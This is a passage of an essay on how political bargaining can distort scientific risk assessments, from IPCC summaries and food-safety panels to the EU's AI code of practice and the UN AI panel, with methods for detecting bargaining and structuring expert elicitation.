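The AI Office published the final code on 10 July 2025. By the end of that month, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Refusing to sign gives less leverage than a veto at the IPCC, because the code went ahead without Meta and the AI Act still applies to the company. A threat by many companies to refuse together would have been harder to ignore, since a code that nobody signs is useless.

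The Commission could not enforce the rules on these models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to the most advanced ones, though Stan reports that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work follows the code. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

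By October the Commission was facing criticism over slow and poorly resourced enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it would keep enforcing the rules. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). That month Lazaro Cabrera, who had criticised the third draft, became a co-chair of the forum that advises on the Act.

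The code has also become a text for lawyers to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, by its literal meaning, legal context and purpose. This is a normal way to interpret a rule, but nobody would use it to estimate the size of a risk.

### Why the list is not a ranking

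Bargaining openly over how much testing a company must pay for is legitimate. The problem would begin if somebody cited the result as a finding that the four main risks are the gravest ones AI poses. The code doesn't support that claim, since a risk could be left off the main list because it is hard to test for or falls under another law.

The Delphi panel of 272 experts put power centralisation among its five most severe risks, but the code mentions concentration of power only as one example on the second list. Both choices could be reasonable, since a company can hardly measure how power is distributed in society by testing a model for 20 days.

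The confusion may become harder to avoid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the code may indicate the norms that shape expectations of AI developers worldwide. Signatories must also keep testing their models for the four main risks, so evidence about those risks will build up faster than evidence about the rest. An assessor who later ranks risks by the amount of evidence for each could reproduce the negotiated list.

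## How can a reader tell that an assessment has been bargained?

A reader who has only the finished text can't apply the working test, which is whether the text would have changed if a student had made the same request. But bargaining tends to leave traces in the wording and in the drafting record. These traces aren't proof, because each can also have an innocent cause.

A trace is stronger evidence of bargaining when it is much more common in bargained texts than in others. Suppose 80 percent of bargained summaries leave out a major finding, but 60 percent of other summaries do too, simply because they are short. An omission then raises the odds of bargaining by only a third. If 30 percent of bargained summaries turn a company's name into "some developers", and 5 percent of the others do, that trace raises the odds sixfold. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show why a reader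 should consider the innocent causes of a trace as carefully as the trace itself. A reader should also avoid counting one cause several times, since a tight word limit can remove a finding, a name and a disagreement at once.

### Signs in the text

The simplest check is to list the main findings of each chapter of the underlying report and look for them in the summary. A missing finding suggests bargaining if somebody had a reason to want it removed. But a summary has to leave out most findings, and authors may reasonably drop one that no minister can act on. Lack of space is a poor explanation if the summary keeps a minor finding from the same chapter, or one with weaker evidence.

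A reader who has an earlier draft can also check whether the deletions are concentrated in the passages where the parties' interests clash. The reader marks those passages, ideally before looking at the changes, and compares how much text they lost with how much the rest lost. If the contested passages lost far more, the clash of interests probably contributed to the deletions. The comparison should exclude deletions that correct a documented mistake, because contested passages attract the most reviewers, who find the most mistakes there.

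Bargaining can also remove names, which is harder to notice. "Models from three companies helped novices attack hospitals" might become "some AI systems may lower barriers to misuse", which is true but no longer embarrasses anyone. Readers can check whether the cited source names the cause or the company. If it does, somebody chose the general term. They may have had a good reason, such as evidence that the finding applies to other companies too, or an ongoing lawsuit.

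Some texts follow every risk with a benefit, which suggests that the writers were balancing the parties' interests instead of weighing the evidence. A reader can check whether each benefit bears on the risk it follows and is supported by equally good evidence. "AI helps attackers find software flaws, but it also helps defenders fix them" passes, because better defence reduces the danger. The benefit of AI helping farmers prepare for droughts would be irrelevant to cyberattacks. But writers with a mandate to cover opportunities as well as risks may produce such pairs without any bargaining.

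Bargaining can widen a range until it includes every expert's estimate. If a draft puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 20 percent and the final version gives 2 to 40, all five experts from the earlier example can sign it. The reader should ask where the new limits came from. A new study would justify them, as would an admission that the draft was overconfident.

A wide range is also honest when the text explains it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports economic forecasts that run from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It ties the highest figure to a scenario of full automation, so readers can see what they would have to believe to accept it. Another of its ranges is less helpful. In the executive summary, the panel writes that the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling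 every four to seven months. A chart later in the report shows that the doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 after October 2024, so the range reflects a change over time, although it reads like uncertainty about a single rate. The cause was probably the need to fit a changing trend into half a sentence, rather than bargaining.

### Signs in the process

A change made without a new study or argument is the closest thing to direct evidence of bargaining. To find one, the reader can compare the references in two versions and read the authors' replies to comments. Such a change isn't proof, because authors can also reread old evidence and realise that they overstated it, and many edits only make a sentence clearer. Saeri and colleagues documented a change well in their Delphi study of 272 experts. They originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it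 to $100 billion after six people tested the survey, explaining that some estimates of current damage from AI already exceeded the lower figure.

Readers can easily find positions that match members' interests and give those matches too much weight. A fairer way to check is to write down beforehand what each member would want if only their interests mattered, then count how often they took that position. These interests may be less obvious than a salary. Of the IPCC authors whom Crippa and Bayer surveyed, 26 percent named future academic or political appointments among their main motives for taking part. But a belief can also come before the interest it matches. An economist who doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, for example, may have joined a technology company because of that belief. A position that goes against a member's interests is therefore more informative than one that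 matches them.

When delegates settle a dispute an hour before a session ends, patience or exhaustion may have decided it. News reports of the session often show the timing. But hard scientific questions also take the longest to settle, so it helps to check how the late agreement changed the text. A wording halfway between two proposals looks like a bargain if nobody had defended either proposal with evidence. In 2013, delegates reportedly approved the IPCC's carbon budget last, but they kept its main finding.

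Finally, a text may leave out a disagreement that its authors have aired elsewhere. Their papers, interviews and surveys of their field will show whether there was one. The omission is innocent if they persuaded one another. Their later publications can help to test this, because someone who returns to the old view a month later probably wasn't persuaded.

### A hundred comments

When an organisation publishes its review comments, a reader can count which ones were accepted. Suppose reviewers send 100 comments on a draft about AI and cyberattacks, of which 60 ask for weaker wording and 40 for stronger. The authors accept 30 of the requests for weaker wording (50 percent) and 10 of the requests for stronger wording (25 percent). If the authors were equally receptive to both, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 percent of the time, so a critic could reasonably suspect that they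 were giving in to the industry.

Then someone sorts the comments by whether they cited evidence.

| | Asked for weaker wording | Asked for stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 28 of 40 accepted (70%) | 7 of 10 accepted (70%) |
| Cited none | 2 of 20 accepted (10%) | 3 of 30 accepted (10%) |
| All comments | 30 of 60 accepted (50%) | 10 of 40 accepted (25%) |

The apparent bias toward weaker wording disappears when the comments are separated by whether they cited evidence. The authors accepted 70 percent of the comments with evidence and 10 percent of those without, whether they asked for weaker or stronger wording. Requests for weaker wording were accepted more often overall because two thirds of them cited evidence, compared with a quarter of the requests for stronger wording.

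Sorting requests by whether they came with evidence can also reveal a bias that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose the authors had accepted half the requests for weaker wording and half the requests for stronger wording. Of the requests for weaker wording, they accepted 9 of the 10 with evidence and 21 of the 50 without. Of the requests for stronger wording, they accepted 19 of the 30 with evidence and 1 of the 10 without. The totals look fair, but requests for weaker wording were accepted more often both with evidence (90 percent to 63 percent) and without it (42 percent to 10 percent).

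Equal rates don't completely clear the authors. A citation can be irrelevant, so it would be better for outsiders to grade the evidence without knowing who sent it. The count also treats a comma correction the same as a change to a main finding. The 10 percent figure would not be reassuring if the two unsupported requests for weaker wording removed the report's most important sentence. Some parties can also cite evidence that others can't get. A company can support its comments with unpublished safety tests, while a civil society group that suspects the tests are flawed has nothing to cite. The authors could apply the same standard to every comment and still produce a text that favors whoever owns the data.

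### Scientists' own caution

Scientists can also make an assessment milder than the evidence warrants without anyone pressuring them. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate danger, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". On their account, scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. They also fear for their reputations, which a false alarm damages more than a missed danger does.

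Brysse and colleagues drew on studies that compared IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year.

The sea-level projections in the 2007 report, which Hansen criticised, show how authors can arrive at a mild figure. They knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than their models had predicted, but they assumed that ice-sheet flow would stay roughly constant and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with caveats. They could instead have used the models anyway with a warning, presented several rough estimates, or described their figure as a probable lower bound. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres. Several of the authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best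 judgement they could with the information they had, which may well be true.

Outside pressure can produce the same restraint. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and the *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's climate scenarios had been worse than the ones in the report.

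To show that the habit doesn't depend on pressure, Brysse and colleagues point to a dispute in which no industry had a stake. When some scientists proposed that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, others resisted partly because the idea seemed too dramatic.

This makes the habit plausible, but the evidence for its size is weak. The comparisons cover a few quantities over short periods, and some of them use much the same data. Some evidence also points the other way, since the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and one of its later statements on hurricanes was somewhat stronger than that of a separate expert review. Critics soon objected that people can use the theory as a shortcut to assume that the truth is worse than whatever scientists report. They are right that it can't correct a particular estimate. The habit may not extend to AI, since a panel that attracts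 people who already worry about AI could overstate the risk.

Caution and bargaining should leave different patterns in an assessment. Habitual caution should already be present in the draft that governments receive, and it should soften dramatic claims whether or not anyone has a stake in them. Bargaining should appear in changes made after the parties have seen the draft, in the passages they care about, and it can make the text more or less alarming. The hardest case to classify is a scientist who tones down a claim for fear of attack. Professional habit would also soften the claim, so even the scientist may not know which was responsible.

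Brysse and colleagues also suggest that the habit may be stronger in groups than in individuals. If so, a panel could publish something milder than most of its members believe, even if nobody outside the panel asked for it.

### Three diagnoses

The table shows which checks a reader can run on three of the exercises described earlier.

| Check | 2014 IPCC summary on mitigation | Delphi panel of 272 experts | UN panel's preliminary report |
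|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with the full text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare drafts or rounds | In part | Perhaps, from the raw data | No |
| Match changes to comments and evidence | Mainly for written comments | In part | No |
| Compare positions with interests | For countries that spoke or commented | Perhaps, from the raw data | No |
| See when agreement came | In part, from news reports | Perhaps, from the raw data | No |
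| Look for missing disagreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the 2014 summary, the largest deletions were where interests clashed. Mach and colleagues found that the whole text grew by 27 percent between the draft and the approved version. At that rate, the section on international cooperation would have reached about 860 words, but it ended up with 233. Political sensitivity alone doesn't explain this, because a section partly about the ethics of mitigation was also sensitive, yet it grew from 911 words to 1,027.

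Scientists' caution is a poor explanation for why the figures on emissions by region and income are missing from the summary. The figures weren't especially dramatic, and cautious scientists would presumably have left them out of the underlying report too.

The word counts for this summary don't separate what the authors cut beforehand from what delegates cut in Berlin, so one check is incomplete. Stavins's account suggests the cuts happened during the Berlin session. Bargaining is still by far the most likely cause of these deletions, but this is no reason to distrust the rest of the summary.

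An apparent sign of bargaining can have an innocent explanation. In the Delphi study, competition between AI developers tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but it is missing from the executive summary's list of the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues include it in the abstract and the main table, so the omission looks like an oversight.

The funding is another possible sign. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. A bank that uses AI models built by other companies would presumably welcome the finding that developers bear much of the responsibility. But Saeri and colleagues write that the bank didn't influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Experts also have an obvious reason to hold developers responsible, since developers design the models.

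The study also reports rankings that don't match. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth by severity. People who were smoothing over disagreements would probably have dropped one of those rankings.

Bargaining is therefore unlikely, but group influence or dropouts may still have affected the results. Saeri and colleagues say all their data are public. If the data are separated by round, anyone can check how much the answers changed between rounds and whether the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

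The UN panel's report is the hardest to judge because it shows several signs of bargaining that a reader can't follow up. In the body, the panel writes that companies largely design the methods for testing the safety of their own models, so assurance depends largely on their goodwill. In the executive summary, the panel leaves out the companies' role and writes only that evaluation methods are "underdeveloped" and that the institutions for independent assessment remain "embryonic".

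The panel names many developers in its box praising open-source AI, but when it describes a 14-year-old boy's suicide after intimate exchanges with a chatbot, it doesn't name the company that made the chatbot. Families have sued such companies, which is a good reason for care, and the panel does name Anthropic when it describes a model with dangerous hacking abilities. In a box on elections, the panel mentions a court that annulled a presidential vote but names the country, Romania, only in a footnote. UN bodies may simply be reluctant to single out member states, but that reluctance also gives governments influence over the text.

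The UN panel's report also omits a disagreement. The Delphi experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the panel's list of areas without confident conclusions doesn't include loss of control over AI, and its passages on that risk don't mention how much experts disagree about the probability. At least one panel member, Aleksandra Korolova, presumably knew about the disagreement, because she co-authored the Delphi study. However, the panel presents its list only as examples, and the omission makes the report sound more certain about a danger, when an AI company would be expected to ask for the opposite.

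Other signs of bargaining are absent. The panel doesn't pair every risk with a benefit, even though its mandate covers opportunities as well as risks. For example, its main takeaway on security and the environment includes no benefits.

Haste could explain all the signs present in a report written in three months, and a reader can't rule that out without published drafts or comments.

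## Can institutions keep the assessors apart from the negotiators?

One way to prevent drift is to give the two jobs to different people. Scientists estimate a danger and publish the result, and governments then bargain over what to do about it. American regulators have argued over this idea since the 1970s, when scientists, companies and campaigners attacked how federal agencies estimated the risks of chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the estimating from the regulating, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually known as the Red Book.

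### A distinction, not a wall

The Red Book's committee defined risk assessment as using the available facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects health. Risk management means choosing what to do about the hazard, which also involves costs, engineering and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two. An agency would publish a written assessment explaining its choice of methods, and independent scientists would review it.

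The committee advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation. It had compared arrangements at four agencies and found no clear advantage in any of them, though it admitted that such comparisons rest largely on judgement. The main problem was a shortage of data, which no reorganisation would fix. Assessors in a separate body would also be slower to answer regulators' questions.

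The committee also did not think that assessment could be free of policy. Toxicologists often have to estimate the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a large dose on rats. Several curves may fit the rat data equally well but give very different risks for people. The committee recommended that agencies choose between such methods in advance, in written guidelines that applied to every chemical and allowed exceptions for unusual evidence. A company whose product is under review will favour whichever curve makes it look safest, but it has less to bargain over if the agency picked the curve years earlier.

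Many people later took the distinction to mean that assessors and managers should be kept apart. D. Warner North, a committee member, told a workshop that the committee had advocated "conceptual distinction, not separation", and that practice had arguably gone too far in separating the two (National Research Council, *Issues in Risk Assessment*, 1993).

Two later committees of the Council brought assessors and negotiators closer together. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the people affected by a decision should help to frame the question from the start. A fishing village, for example, gains little from an accurate estimate of the risk to people who eat fish once a month. *Science and Decisions* (2009) asked agencies to identify the options for reducing a risk before assessing it, so that assessors could compare them. It wanted stakeholders involved at every stage without compromising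 the technical estimate, over which they would still have no say.

### Safe, but unwelcome

International food safety comes closer to full separation. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which two UN agencies convene, assesses additives and the residues that veterinary drugs leave in meat. Governments then negotiate standards in the Codex Alimentarius Commission.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) require a "functional separation" between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them. Governments set the general policy for assessments beforehand and decide afterwards what to do about any remaining uncertainty. The experts must publicly declare conflicts of interest, and their report should record minority opinions. The principles don't give governments a right to approve or edit the experts' estimate.

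The arrangement usually produces agreement. Alemanno and Capodieci (2012) note in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* that Codex adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus, with well over a hundred countries taking part. Most of these standards are presumably uncontroversial, so cases where a lot of money is at stake are a better test.

JECFA assessed ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended limits on residues in meat. Exporters such as the United States and Brazil wanted Codex to adopt the limits because, as Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains, a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge import bans at the World Trade Organization. The European Union and China had such bans. Codex adopted the limits in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67. One country changing sides would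 have produced a tie without changing JECFA's estimate.

The dispute over zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, shows that separation lets a government accept that a product is safe and still oppose it. The American delegation wrote in its report on the 2021 session that governments had failed to adopt limits even though they agreed that JECFA's assessment was robust (USDA, 2021). The Americans wanted the limits and had a reason to describe the meeting this way. But *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Jukes, 2023) reports that two years later the Commission accepted JECFA's finding of no evidence of harm to consumers and still had to settle the matter by a vote. At an IPCC plenary, a government with similar motives has to challenge the wording of the assessment itself.

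With ractopamine, the opponents did dispute the science. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cites the EU's own assessor, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which had concluded that there was too little data to propose any limit. JECFA had relied on a study of just six volunteers, which EFSA considered inadequate. This conclusion suited the EU, which bans growth promoters anyway. But EFSA later confirmed JECFA's assessment of zilpaterol, which didn't suit the EU, so it probably wasn't just following EU policy.

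### A summary that governments don't approve

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has relied on expert panels since 1989. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference for the panels*, each panel's leaders chose its experts and prepared its executive summary. The scientific panel's summary was to be ten pages that policymakers could understand. The terms listed no step for governments to approve the summaries. A working group of governments then combined the panels' reports and drafted recommendations, so the governments had their own text to bargain over.

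Governments can also ask the panels questions. According to UNEP's *Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP)*, in 2024 and 2025 the scientists reported on emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in response to governments' decisions.

In *Assessment Panels*, the treaty's secretariat credits the panels with helping governments reach informed decisions. The secretariat is hardly neutral. The ozone problem was also easier to solve than climate change, because relatively few companies made the chemicals and they found substitutes. Nobody can say how much the panels' independence contributed, but the treaty shows that governments will act on a summary they haven't approved line by line.

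Politics entered the process through exemptions. Rich countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except where there was no feasible alternative. A technical committee under the panels assessed the exemption requests, but governments could not agree on them. At an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, the United States won an exemption for 35 percent of its 1991 baseline, and governments ordered a review of the committee's working procedures. Even when governments can't edit an assessment, they can change the rules for the people who write it. Whether an alternative is feasible also depends partly on what a farmer can afford, so the committee's work was much closer to the negotiation than the atmospheric scientists' work was.

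### The 2010 review of the IPCC

The IPCC has never separated the roles in this way, though it had a good opportunity to reconsider in 2010. After one of its reports wrongly suggested that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The reviewers kept the partnership between scientists and governments, which *Climate change assessments* (2010), their report, called the IPCC's major strength.

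The reviewers had doubts about how plenaries work, however. People who answered their questionnaire raised more concerns about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the process. Sessions commonly end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and people who can stay awake. An author may also have to contradict a delegate from their own government, who may be their employer. The reviewers thought governments' diverse agendas might cancel out. Sometimes they will, but two governments can also trade concessions that weaken two paragraphs, as in the earlier example of cyberattacks and jobs.

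The review's one formal recommendation on approval was that governments should comment in writing before the plenary. An earlier version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* already included a government review of the summaries, so this was less of a reform than it sounds. The reviewers also floated two stronger ideas. Delegates could lose the right to raise new issues from the floor, or they could adopt the summary a section at a time and concentrate on its main messages. Adopting whole sections would give delegates less reason to fight over an adjective, though a determined government could still hold up a section to get one changed.

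The IPCC set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, but delegates still approve summaries line by line, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes. Written comments haven't replaced revision in the plenary session, where almost a third of the revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts were made.

The reviewers' recommendation on uncertainty may matter more for bargaining than their recommendation on approval. They found that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. One statement was that health risks from heatwaves in Central and Eastern Europe would increase, with no mention of when or under what conditions. Negotiators like such sentences because everyone can agree to them. The reviewers wanted authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. Under that rule, negotiators could still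 agree on a vague sentence, but they couldn't make it seem precise by attaching a number.

### How much evidence is enough?

All these arrangements assume that experts can estimate a danger without deciding how much it matters. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want to be surer that a drug isn't lethal than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

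Suppose missing a real danger is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, and the danger has probability *p* of being real. Staying silent has an expected loss of *r* × *p*, and giving a warning has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. A warning is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If missing the danger is nine times worse, it is 10 percent. Two assessors who both put the probability at 20 percent can disagree about whether to write "AI models help novices carry out cyberattacks" because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

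The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let somebody else decide. Rudner had already argued that to report a probability of 20 percent, a scientist must first accept that the evidence supports that figure, which is another judgement about when evidence is good enough.

Heather Douglas took the argument further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is a study in which pathologists looked for tumours in the livers of rats exposed to dioxin. Before anyone calculates a probability, the pathologists have to choose how to classify borderline slides. Counting them as tumours would raise more false alarms, and leaving them out would miss more real cancers.

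The disagreement over ractopamine may be of this kind. Whether six volunteers are enough depends partly on whether it is worse to expose consumers to a small unknown risk or to keep a harmless drug off the market.

If Rudner and Douglas are right, complete separation is impossible, but that doesn't justify bargaining. Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't replace evidence. A delegate who wants a softer sentence because of an election at home is letting political interests replace evidence, not asking for a higher standard of proof.

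### Drawing a map instead

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the Berlin session on mitigation, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a way to manage the problem in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They compare scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The scientists set out several routes, each with its goals, assumptions, costs and side effects, instead of hiding value choices or making them for everyone. People may revise their goals once they see a route's consequences.

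In an imaginary trial of whether AI helps with cyberattacks, 40 novices try to break into test systems, 20 with an AI model and 20 with a search engine. Eight succeed with the model and four with the search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15 percent of the time. Two assessors can read this result correctly and still describe it differently. One who follows the usual 5 percent convention will write that the trial found no significant effect, while a colleague worried about attacks on hospitals will call it an early warning.

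Suppose that, given this trial and everything else they know, the assessors estimate a 30 percent chance that the model substantially helps novices. They can then show a minister how the decision depends on a value judgement that is the minister's to make.

| How bad is missing a real danger, compared with a needless restriction? | Restrict the model if the chance is above | Decision at 30 percent |
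|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Don't restrict |
| Three times worse | 25% | Restrict |
| Nine times worse | 10% | Restrict |

This works rather well because a company that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad can argue for the top row in public without having to attack the trial.

But the 30 percent also depends on choices. If two of the eight successful novices got into a system but couldn't do anything there, a strict count would exclude them, giving 6 against 4 and halving the gap. An assessment involves dozens of such choices, and ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible maps. Somebody has to pick the few that readers will see, and governments can bargain over that too. In Berlin, delegates removed one map of the problem, the figures that sorted emissions by income.

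The Red Book's guidelines are a better remedy for the small choices. If the assessors decide before the trial what counts as a break-in, nobody yet knows whom the rule will favour. But a company with a very capable model can still guess that a generous count will hurt it, and guidelines for AI would need frequent revision.

### Two tracks for AI

In August 2024, the UN had not yet decided what its AI panel would look like. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, and recommended two. In one, governments and scientists would write a broad UN report together, much as they do at the IPCC. In the other, independent scientists would report every year on the risks of the most advanced AI, and governments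 would do little more than endorse the questions.

| | Proposed in 2024 | In place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in the UN report | Write it jointly with scientists | Hear briefings and comment |
| Pace of the UN report | A cycle of several years | Annual |
| Control of the independent report | Independent academics | The chair and the writers |
| Host of the independent report | A permanent international organisation | The UK, until the countries find another home |

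The independent track exists roughly as Pouget and colleagues wanted, except for the permanent host. They had considered the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of government AI safety institutes, but found shortcomings in each. The UN track is very different from their proposal. The result is two expert reports and no report that governments approve.

Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support. The first fear looks exaggerated so far, since the UN panel wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophe. The second is harder to dismiss. The Center for Global Development, drawing lessons from the IPCC for a new panel on drug-resistant infections, also argues that those who must act on an assessment need to take part in it.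 No government has to defend the UN panel's findings as its own, and the United States has rejected the panel altogether.

A weakness of the proposal was that governments could have approved a mild UN report and quoted it instead of a more alarming one from independent scientists. Pouget and colleagues foresaw pressure to make the findings match, and they advised against tying the publication of one report to the other. But readers could have compared the two reports and seen what the negotiators had left out. They can't do that with two reports that share some contributors and that nobody negotiated line by line.

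An independent report can at least include an objection without being rewritten to satisfy it. The 2024 interim edition of the Safety Report was published with a short dissent from Ireland's representative on its advisory panel, who complained that its tone was "excessively negative".

Governments could also take some ownership of the UN panel's work without editing it. Pouget and colleagues describe the UN's scientific committee on radiation, where governments supply data and review drafts but don't approve the reports, which the General Assembly then acknowledges in a resolution. They doubt that this would suit AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards. Delegates would still haggle over whether to "welcome" an AI report or merely "note" it, as they did over the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C, but the dispute would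 be about the wording of their own resolution rather than the report.

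## How should a panel collect, combine and report its judgements?

Even without governments in the room, experts need a way to combine their opinions into one result. They can still defer to the most senior member or settle on wording that nobody minds. Structured expert elicitation procedures try to prevent this. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed the usual steps one by one and found that experiments support some of them, while others rest on practicality or intuition.

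### Ask something that events could settle

A panel needs a question whose answer somebody could, in principle, look up. Otherwise, two experts can disagree about whether AI-aided cyberattacks are a "serious" risk even when they agree about what will happen. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that is possible in principle but impractical.

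Panelists can misread even a numerical question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how AI would change ransomware attacks, and gave them two starting figures: 30 percent of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the same questions to two panels of language models. When estimating the size of the ransom, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. They were answering a different question from the human experts, which made them seem to expect much smaller ransoms. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one panel came within 6 percent of the human median.

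### Choose the panel and disclose its interests

Hanea and colleagues advise that the people who design the exercise and lead the discussion should have no stake in the decision. Experts who have a stake should disclose it before anyone gives an estimate, so readers can later recalculate the result without their estimates.

Reputation is a poor guide to choosing panel members. Hanea and colleagues cite research in which neither experts' credentials nor their peers' recommendations correlated with how well they judged uncertain facts. They suggest recruiting people with varied knowledge and backgrounds. Five to twelve members are usually enough, because one unusual answer can distort a smaller group's result and members beyond twelve add little.

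### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

The IDEA protocol, named after the steps investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a modified Delphi process in which the experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version for AI:

1. Each expert studies the background material alone and makes a private estimate. For each quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
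2. The organiser collates the answers and leads a discussion of the points on which they differ most.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate. Nobody has to agree with the others or change their answer.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

As in other Delphi surveys, the private first estimates keep early speakers from swaying the rest. Asking for a range as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. The discussion lets experts question each other's evidence. The second round is also private, so experts who lost an argument don't have to pretend to be convinced.

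In SHELF, another well-known protocol, the experts try to agree on a single set of probabilities after the discussion. This is closer to negotiation, because a stubborn member can hold out for a concession. It may still work well among people with no stake in the answer. Hanea and colleagues report a trial in which three experts' agreed judgement was better than any of their initial estimates, but that is very little evidence.

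IDEA has had more testing. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which 76 participants, in eight groups, judged 14 events at the Great Barrier Reef. Hanea and colleagues conclude from several such exercises that discussion usually improves the group's estimate, and that experts tend to keep their first answer unless they hear a good reason to change it.

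The ransomware study used IDEA, and Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the spread of the experts' judgements, by their measure, fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. The experts moved towards the group's average but rarely mentioned it in their written reasons, which suggests that the group influenced them more than those reasons show. A panel should therefore publish its judgements from both rounds.

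The protocol is also hard work. One ransomware scenario required each expert to give 50 sets of estimates, with reasons, but Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable. Tired experts may find it easier to copy the group.

### Weighting experts by their record

The organiser should choose the formula for combining estimates before seeing any of them, or whoever dislikes the result can argue for a different formula. The median limits the effect of exaggerated estimates, but it gives poor judges as much weight as good ones. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

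The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 90 percent of the true answers will fall between the low and high numbers, split evenly around the middle one. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert who judges uncertainty well would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions.

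| | Truth below the low number | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above the high number | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
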